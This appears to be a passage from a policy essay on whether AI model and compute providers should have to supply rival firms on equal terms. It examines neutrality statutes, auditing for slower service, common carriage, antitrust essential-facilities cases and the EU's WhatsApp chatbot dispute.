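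Anthropic, meanwhile, kept supplying Cursor, even though Cursor's new owner also makes a rival model. IDC suspects that Anthropic wanted to protect its access to SpaceX's compute. If so, Anthropic treated two coding companies in similar positions differently because it needed compute from the owner of one. This difference in treatment is better evidence of discrimination than either cut-off alone, but IDC is inferring the motive, and Anthropic may have kept supplying Cursor because it had more capacity in 2026.

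Ramzanali and Rajan write that their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting back Windsurf's access. Anthropic probably could not have relied on its "odd" explanation, because the draft makes no exception for a customer's likely sale to a competitor. OpenAI has a better defence in the Cursor case, because a customer whose owner has already broken the terms is arguably not in the same position as other customers. A regulator would want to know whether OpenAI treats other companies with similar histories the same way, and whether audits or a ban on storing answers would have been enough.

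European law would not have filled the gap. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that the EU's cloud-switching rules protect customers who leave a provider but not those whom a provider drops. The Digital Markets Act bans several kinds of discrimination by large platforms, but Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission decided against extending it to generative AI.

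### Sharing capacity when it is short

The sample statute would stop a provider from serving its affiliates first in a shortage, but it has no rule for dividing the available capacity. Suppose a provider can answer 80 million requests an hour. Its own coding tool needs 50 million, and outside customers need another 50 million. If the provider serves its own tool first, outside customers get 30 million, or 60% of what they need. If it fills the same share of everyone's requests, the tool and the outside customers each get 40 million, or 80% of what they need.

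If a provider short of capacity fills the same proportion of every customer's request, customers can ask for more than they need to get a larger share. Allocating capacity by past consumption prevents this but disadvantages fast-growing start-ups. American oil pipelines, which are common carriers, have the same problem, and many allocate space by past shipments while reserving a small part for newcomers. A model provider could do much the same.

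The provider could also raise the price until demand falls to 80 million. But payments for its own tool's usage would stay within the company, so only outside customers would have a strong reason to cut back.

The same difficulty weakens equal-price rules even when there is no shortage. If a million tokens cost $4 to serve and the provider charges everyone $10, including its own tool, it can still sell the tool's service to users for $9. An outside competitor that matches this price loses $1 per million tokens before paying its other costs, while the provider as a whole earns $5. Antitrust lawyers call this a margin squeeze.

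Yoo (2018) points out in *Common Carriage's Domain* that common carriers have typically faced price regulation as well as a duty not to discriminate. One reason is that a carrier can charge all its competitors the same wholesale price and still squeeze them by setting its own retail price too low for them to match. Telephone regulators sometimes addressed this by requiring a company's retail price to cover the wholesale price it charged competitors. A neutrality law for models would probably need a similar test, which is easier to apply than a full price formula but still requires access to the provider's accounts.

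### Detecting worse service

Anthropic's cut to Windsurf's supply was public. A provider could discriminate less visibly by answering a competitor's requests slightly more slowly or refusing them slightly more often. Besanson and Celani expect discrimination to take this form, because outsiders can't see how the provider queues requests and the provider can blame capacity or safety.

One proposal would have an auditor compare the service a provider gives its own products with the service it gives similar outside customers, over a rolling seven-day period. The auditor would compare refusal rates and the slowest response times, since an average can hide long delays. Slow responses could be measured by the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of requests finish. The provider would have to explain any lasting gap of more than about 15%.

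Suppose an outside coding company complains that the provider serves it more slowly than the provider's own tool. The auditor starts with all of the company's requests, then keeps only those that resemble the tool's.

| Outside requests included | Provider's own tool, 95th percentile | Outside company, 95th percentile | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.0 seconds | 5.2 seconds | 30% |
| Same region, load and service tier | 4.0 seconds | 4.8 seconds | 20% |
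| Also the same type and length | 4.0 seconds | 4.4 seconds | 10% |

The complaint fails here because most of the gap comes from where the outside company's users are, what it pays for and what it asks the model to do. If the gap had stayed at 20%, the provider would have needed a documented reason. Besanson and Celani accept real efficiencies, such as running the provider's own tool close to the model or reusing stored results, but putting the tool's requests at the front of the queue would not count as one.

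The distinction is hard to apply because a provider may be able to offer outside customers the same stored-result system but choose not to. In that case, both the saving and the favouritism are real, and timing measurements can't separate them.

Comparing refusal rates also requires a large sample. If a provider refuses 20 of 1,000 requests from its own tool and 24 of 1,000 from an outside company's, the outside company's refusal rate is 20% higher, but chance could easily explain the difference. If each tool sends 100,000 requests and the provider refuses 2,000 and 2,400 of them, the difference is still 20%, but chance is no longer a plausible explanation. Outside companies can count the refusals they receive, but an auditor would need the provider's logs or many test accounts to measure the refusal rate for the provider's own tool.

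Besanson and Celani give 15% only as an example of a practical threshold and offer no evidence that harm begins there. A provider could stay under that threshold by keeping rivals 14% slower indefinitely. The timing test would also miss features and models that a provider withholds completely, as OpenAI did with Astra, though a published list of who can use each one would reveal them.

Agents create another opportunity for favouritism, because a model that chooses between outside tools can send business to its owner's partners. Besanson and Celani therefore want records of the tools that were available, the one the model chose and any commercial deal that affected the choice.

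### Does common carrier law fit?

Yoo argues that common carriage works best under five conditions: the product is a commodity, it connects simply to other products, the technology is stable and uniform, the network is complete, and demand for each firm's service is steady. He developed the test mainly for broadband, and frontier models meet most of the conditions less well than broadband does. Models differ in ways that matter to buyers, new versions arrive every few months, capacity is still short, and demand for each firm's models shifts quickly. Only the connection is fairly simple, as OpenRouter shows by offering many providers' models through one interface.

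These conditions matter most for rules about quality, because a legal research tool and a coding agent are much harder to compare than two customers who buy the same electricity. An outright refusal to serve a customer because of who owns it is easier to identify, however quickly the technology changes. Yoo's argument is therefore a good reason to begin with rules against refusals and leave exact equality of service for later.

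His history also helps the proposal, because taxis and inns had common carrier duties without being monopolies. Supporters of neutrality therefore don't have to prove that frontier AI is a natural monopoly. But courts have usually looked for a business that offers to serve the public indiscriminately, so one that negotiates with each customer may not qualify as a common carrier. OpenAI says it typically uses custom contracts for partners as large as SpaceX. Without a new statute, OpenAI could argue that this part of its business was never common carriage.

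Reid (2024), in *Uncommon Carriage*, doubts that there is a coherent law of common carriage to apply. Courts and legislatures built different regimes for telephones, cable television and internet access, and the term "common carriage" obscures three separate questions: which companies to cover, what duties to impose, and whether the First Amendment, the US Constitution's protection of free speech, allows those duties. This criticism weakens the railway analogy more than it weakens the sample statute, which lists its own duties and never calls providers common carriers. But it means supporters can't rely on centuries of tradition to answer a constitutional challenge.

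The closest Supreme Court case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies could remove or demote posts. The court sent the cases back without a final ruling on either law. But the majority wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed.

A model provider makes comparable choices when it trains a model to refuse certain requests, so a law that forced the model to answer them would be vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. A law requiring the provider to serve two coding tools at equal speed would be much safer, because it regulates a commercial service, not content. Cases between these two are harder. If a provider refused to supply the model for a political campaign's chatbot because it disliked the campaign's message, the sample statute might forbid the refusal,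 but the provider would have a serious free-speech defence.

Existing telecommunications law offers little basis for an equal-terms requirement. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. The court held that broadband is an "information service" under the Communications Act, and the FCC can't impose common carrier duties on those services. The Act's definition, which Yoo quotes, includes generating, transforming and processing information, so it fits a language model even better than broadband. The judges also gave no special weight to the agency's own reading of the law, which suggests that an ambitious FTC rule would be vulnerable in court. Legislation by Congress looks like the only secure way to impose the requirement at the federal level.

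Congress does not appear to be taking it. The nearest bill is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on July 21, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes a framework for people to appoint agents to act for them online. That could help agent developers get access to large platforms, but a start-up's access to a model is a different problem. Another bill, described in *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (Office of Representative Sara Jacobs, 2026), concerns what developers disclose about building and training their models.

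### Restricted models and refusals on safety grounds

A duty to serve everyone conflicts with the way companies now release some of their most capable models. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. By November, organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply to use a newer version, Mythos 5.2, while other customers got the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. The US government had placed its own limits on such models in June.

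The sample statute handles government limits well enough, since it would not require a provider to break another law or to serve companies that foreign adversaries control or that appear on federal sanctions and security lists. Its exception for providers' voluntary restrictions is badly worded. Ramzanali and Rajan clearly intend to let providers deal with fraud and security risks, but the exception says that the law does not require a provider to protect against malicious activity, when it should say that the law does not prevent a provider from doing so.

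Better wording would not fully resolve the conflict. The exception covers malicious or illegal activity, but Anthropic restricted Mythos because the model could be dangerous even if most applicants were honest. Anthropic would have to argue that an applicant with good security and a legitimate need is in a different position from one without them. That argument is reasonable, but accepting it would also let a provider write seemingly neutral criteria that favor its partners over its competitors.

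Requiring equal access to new versions could also cut short safety testing. Developers often use a new model internally before they sell it, which gives them time to test it. If the law treats this as favouring their own products, they can comply by keeping the model from their product teams or by releasing it to everyone sooner. Commercial pressure favours early release. An exemption for testing would help, provided it did not also cover months of using the model to build a competing application.

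Ramzanali and Rajan leave open who would enforce the law, mentioning the FTC, the FCC or a new agency, possibly with lawsuits by states and private companies. A competition agency knows how to investigate a provider's motive for refusing a customer, but may not be able to judge whether a model's hacking ability justifies a restriction. If any refused customer can sue, a provider may accept risky customers to avoid the cost of lawsuits. But a provider whose refusals can't be challenged could easily use safety as an excuse to exclude a rival.

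A workable compromise would require the provider to publish its safety criteria before any dispute and apply them to its own affiliates. An agency with technical staff could then examine the evidence in private. Windsurf would have been a simple case, because neither of Anthropic's explanations was about safety. Cursor would be harder, because OpenAI cited both broken contracts and its responsibility for how customers use Astra.

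OpenAI let Cursor keep the models it already had for eleven more weeks but withheld the new one. The agency could order the same arrangement while it decides, which would keep a customer's product running without forcing the release of a possibly dangerous model. It would still have to rule quickly, since a coding company could lose many of its users during a few months without the best model.

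## Access through antitrust: the essential facilities doctrine

A company that loses access to compute or a model can sue under existing antitrust law without waiting for Congress to pass a neutrality statute. Its best precedent is *MCI v. AT&T*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1983. MCI sold long-distance telephone service, but it needed AT&T's local networks to reach most homes and offices, and AT&T refused to connect some of its services. The court upheld a jury's finding that the refusal was illegal. Under the court's test, the company seeking access must show that:

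- a monopolist controls the essential facility;
- a competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it;
- the monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it;
- the monopolist could feasibly provide it.

MCI could meet the test because no rival was going to run a second telephone line to every house. The test is much harder to meet for compute and frontier models because several suppliers offer them.

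### Applying the test to compute and models

Suppose Amazon refuses to rent compute to a start-up whose models compete with Amazon's, and OpenAI refuses to sell access to its newest model to a coding company that competes with Codex. The start-up and the coding company could probably show that access is feasible, since Amazon and OpenAI already serve thousands of other customers. A shortage of compute would weaken that argument, because Amazon or OpenAI would have to take capacity from one customer to serve another.

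An outright refusal is also easy to prove, but many disputes are less clear. Anthropic left Windsurf with some access to Claude, and the start-up in the FTC's cloud investigation kept its account but lost its place in the queue. In such cases, a court would have to decide how bad the service must become before it counts as a refusal.

Proving monopoly power is a bigger obstacle. The antitrust lawyer John Taladay writes in CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Essential Digital Facilities* (2023) that American courts typically require a market share above 70% and almost never find a monopoly below 50%. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold less than 70% of the cloud market, and courts generally don't add rivals' shares together. The start-up would need to persuade a judge that the relevant market is narrower, such as very large clusters of the newest chips. Monopoly power would be easier to prove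 against Nvidia because of its share of AI chips, but the doctrine only helps companies that compete with the monopolist.

The coding company has a better chance than it would have had a year ago. Menlo Ventures puts Anthropic's share of enterprise API spending at 55%, which is high enough for a court to consider a monopoly claim. But a16z's January survey put OpenAI's share at a similar level, so either company could defend itself with evidence that the other was ahead. Courts also look for lasting market power, and the market leader has already changed once.

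The duplication requirement is even harder to meet. The start-up can't build a $10 billion data centre and the coding company can't train a frontier model, but a court would also consider what they could buy elsewhere. Taladay cites an appeals court ruling that a facility is essential only if controlling it brings "the power to eliminate competition in the downstream market". Windsurf's users moved to other coding tools, so the cut hurt one competitor but did not eliminate competition. Cursor could still offer Anthropic's models after OpenAI stopped supplying it.

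A coding company's claim would be strongest if one lab were far ahead and no other model could do the job. The same would be true of a security company that needed a model with the hacking ability of Mythos. But a model's unusual abilities could also strengthen a lab's argument that wider access is too dangerous to be feasible.

### Why American courts rarely order access

Even a customer that met every part of the MCI test might lose, because the Supreme Court has never endorsed that test. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of a rival telephone company complained that Verizon gave competitors poor access to its local network. The court declined to recognise or repudiate the essential facilities doctrine, writing that "we have never recognized such a doctrine". It warned that forced sharing can reduce the monopolist's incentive to invest and a rival's incentive to build its own facility.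 It also doubted that judges could set the terms of access well.

Another reason for the decision was that telecommunications law already required Verizon to share, and regulators were enforcing the requirement. No regulator does this for AI models, so that part of *Trinko* helps AI customers. But if Congress passed a neutrality statute, the new agency's powers could give judges a reason to dismiss antitrust claims, even if the statute expressly preserved antitrust law, as the one in *Trinko* did.

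The most promising exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (Hovenkamp, 2022) describes how the owner of most of Aspen's ski slopes ended a joint ticket with its smaller neighbour, then refused to sell the neighbour lift tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the owner, and later treated the owner's willingness to give up profitable sales as a sign that it wanted to harm a competitor.

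OpenAI's withdrawal from Cursor resembles *Aspen* because OpenAI ended an existing, voluntary arrangement, but its concern about distillation gives it another explanation for withdrawing. Windsurf's case is weaker because Anthropic was short of capacity and could probably sell the same compute to someone else without losing money.

*Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009) bars most complaints about price. Internet providers said that AT&T charged them so much for wholesale access, and its own customers so little, that they couldn't compete. The Supreme Court held that a company with no antitrust duty to supply its rivals doesn't have to leave them a profit margin. The same rule would protect a model provider that squeezed the margins of rival coding tools. A claim of below-cost pricing would also fail if the price of the provider's own tool covered the cost of serving the model.

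### Should courts revive the doctrine?

Phillip Areeda, a co-author of the leading American antitrust treatise, called the doctrine an "epithet in need of limiting principles" in 1990. He thought courts should order sharing only where it was likely to improve competition substantially, and never where the judge would have to supervise it day to day as a regulator does. A judge could fairly easily order OpenAI to sell Cursor a model at the published API price, but making sure Cursor got the same speed and capacity as Codex would require the supervision Areeda wanted courts to avoid.

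The law professor Nikolas Guggenberger wrote in 2021 that it was "high time to revive, renew, and expand" the doctrine for digital markets. In the CPI Antitrust Chronicle, he argues that many objections to it are myths, including the claim that a monopolist gains nothing by taking over neighbouring markets because it can already collect the whole monopoly profit in the price of its input. AI gives some reason to agree with him. The maker of a popular coding tool can send users' requests to the cheapest model, or use their data to train its own, so a model company has good reason to want control of the tool.

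Hovenkamp would separate two kinds of refusal to deal that courts now judge by the same standard. Suppose a company has the only satellite network that can bring fast internet to rural homes. In a "primary" refusal, it won't let a rival internet provider use the satellites. Hovenkamp would usually allow this, because a duty to share with direct rivals could discourage companies from building satellites. In a "secondary" refusal, the company blocks other firms' internet telephone services so that its customers have to use the company's own service. He would treat this like tying, in which a monopolist makes customers take a second product along with the one they want. He would hold the company liable if it shut competitors out of a substantial part of the telephone market.

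Most of the AI disputes look secondary, because cloud companies compete with their customers in models and model companies compete with theirs in applications. Distillation complicates the distinction, because a customer can use the same API to run a coding tool and to train a rival model. OpenAI could say that its refusal to supply Cursor protected the product it had invested in, while Cursor could say that it protected Codex. Hovenkamp's reform would give Cursor a fairer hearing, but Cursor would still have to prove that OpenAI was a monopolist.

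Courts could also treat access as a remedy for other misconduct, an approach the law professor Thomas Nachbar defends in the same issue as Guggenberger. The US case against Google's search business worked roughly this way. A judge found that Google had protected its monopoly with exclusive distribution deals, and in 2025 ordered it to share some search data with competitors. A court could similarly order access to compute or models if a provider had broken some other antitrust rule.

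### Partnerships and the queue for chips

In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) doubts that the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers break any rule. He sees them as an efficient division of labour, in which cloud companies supply money and computing infrastructure while developers supply expertise. Most developers work with several cloud companies, so he expects little harm from exclusion. The partnerships can also add competitors, because they let developers enter the market without paying for their own data centres.

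OpenAI's history partly supports Barnett. Microsoft was at first its exclusive cloud provider, and OpenAI later negotiated the freedom to buy elsewhere. But OpenAI had far more bargaining power than a start-up waiting for chips. Barnett's argument mostly concerns what the partners gain, and a partnership that is efficient for them can still harm a third company, such as the start-up in the FTC's January 2025 report. One example doesn't show how often this happens, and the start-up would probably lose under the MCI test if it could rent chips from another provider.

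Barnett also argues that digital leaders fall quickly, citing Nokia and BlackBerry. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, point to Google, which still dominated search in 2024 despite the billions Microsoft had spent on Bing. These examples are weak evidence of how long a lead in AI will last.

### European law is easier on some claimants

European courts also began with a strict test. In *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice required the publisher to show that access was indispensable, that refusal would eliminate all competition from the publisher, and that the rival had no objective justification for refusing. To prove that access was indispensable, the publisher had to show that a second network would be uneconomic even for a publisher as large as its rival; being too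 small to afford its own network wasn't enough. A start-up seeking compute from Amazon would fail that test, since Microsoft and Google have built comparable clouds.

The *Android Auto* judgment of February 2025 relaxed the requirement that access be indispensable. Google had refused to make an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The court held that access need not be indispensable if the dominant company built its platform "with a view to enabling third-party undertakings to use it", as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. It can be enough that access makes the app more attractive to consumers. Google could still refuse for good reasons, such as a threat to the platform's security.

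| Test | When it applies | What the customer must show about alternatives | A coding company that loses API access |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MCI* (US) | A monopolist refuses a competitor | It can't reasonably duplicate the facility | Loses if another lab's model will do |
| *Bronner* (EU) | A dominant company built the facility for itself | No real or potential substitute exists | Loses if another lab's model will do |
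| *Android Auto* (EU) | A dominant company built the platform for others to use | Access makes its product more attractive | Could win even if other models exist |

A model API seems to fit *Android Auto* well, because outside developers are its intended users. The provider must still be dominant, but European courts normally presume dominance at a 50% market share, while American courts usually require 70%. European courts also treat a margin squeeze as an abuse in its own right, so a dominant provider would risk liability if its own tool would lose money paying the wholesale price it charges outsiders.

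Zapata Sevilla's *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets* argued in 2024, before *Android Auto*, for a stricter standard for requiring access. Large technology companies were still competing to establish their models, and he worried that a broad duty to share would discourage them from investing. He expected access problems mainly with frontier models that serve the general public, and thought the case for access would fail where viable alternatives existed.

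*Android Auto* makes his position harder to defend for APIs, but it also creates a problem he would recognise. A lab that sells access to its best model and later withdraws it risks being judged under the test that is easier for claimants to meet, while a lab that keeps the model for its own products may still be protected by *Bronner*. A rule meant to keep platforms open could therefore lead some labs never to offer access.

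### Meta and the rival chatbots

In the first big European test, AI companies are the customers being excluded. Until January 2026, WhatsApp users could chat with assistants such as ChatGPT and Perplexity as well as Meta's own. On October 15, 2025, Meta changed the terms of its WhatsApp Business API to exclude rival general-purpose assistants. The change applied immediately to new assistants and from January 15, 2026 to existing ones.

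The Italian Competition Authority acted first. Its *Meta AI* (2025) announced on December 24 that Meta had to suspend the new terms during the investigation. The authority found that the exclusion could seriously and irreparably harm competition. Italy later closed its case because the European Commission extended its own investigation to Italy in April 2026, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta* reported.

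Meta had let rival assistants return in March, for a fee. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the fee appeared to have the same effect as a ban. On June 9 the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Meta promised to appeal and complained that OpenAI would get for free a product that other European businesses pay for. That objection has some force, but Meta's fee also shows that a company can easily undo a duty to grant access if nobody controls the price.

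The Commission published its full decision in October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them. The order can last up to three years while the investigation continues.

To win the main case, the Commission will need stronger proof. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* notes that the threshold is lower when a company withdraws access it had already granted, but predicts a dispute over whether WhatsApp is indispensable or merely attractive. Under *Android Auto*, WhatsApp arguably doesn't have to be indispensable. If the Commission won on that point, that would help customers such as Windsurf more than the outcome of the case would, because no model provider has a network of users that makes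 it dominant in the way WhatsApp is.

### Lawsuits or rules made in advance

The WhatsApp case is partial evidence against Narechania and Sitaraman's complaint that antitrust is slow. Italy intervened ten weeks after Meta changed its terms, before existing assistants had to leave WhatsApp. The Commission took almost eight months, still much faster than the American search case against Google, where nearly five years passed between the lawsuit and the order to share data. Stucke and Ezrachi warn that keeping a market open is far easier than reopening it.

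Temporary orders are less dependable than this record suggests. According to Steptoe, the Commission imposed one on the data company IMS Health in 2001, but a court suspended it within months and the Commission eventually withdrew it. American judges can issue preliminary injunctions, but the customer usually has to show that it is likely to win, and *Trinko* makes that difficult.

Rules made in advance can fail to cover a dispute. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which became law shortly before ChatGPT appeared, imposes duties on large "gatekeeper" platforms, including Meta. Steptoe finds that none of these duties properly fits Meta's exclusion of rival assistants. The duty to open messaging services, for example, protects other messaging companies rather than AI assistants. The Commission had to use ordinary antitrust law instead.

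The Act has been more useful where its duties cover the facility that rivals need. On July 16, 2026, the Commission issued binding measures under the Act on how Google must open Android to AI assistants, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. The Act names cloud computing, but not generative AI, among the services it covers. In November 2025, the Commission began investigating whether to bring Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses under it.

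Ramzanali and Rajan's neutrality statute would not have covered the WhatsApp dispute either, because it applies to companies that provide models, not to the messaging services people use to reach those models. Lawmakers who write rules in advance have to guess where the next bottleneck will be, while antitrust authorities can wait to see where it appears. By then, however, some of the excluded companies may have lost their customers.
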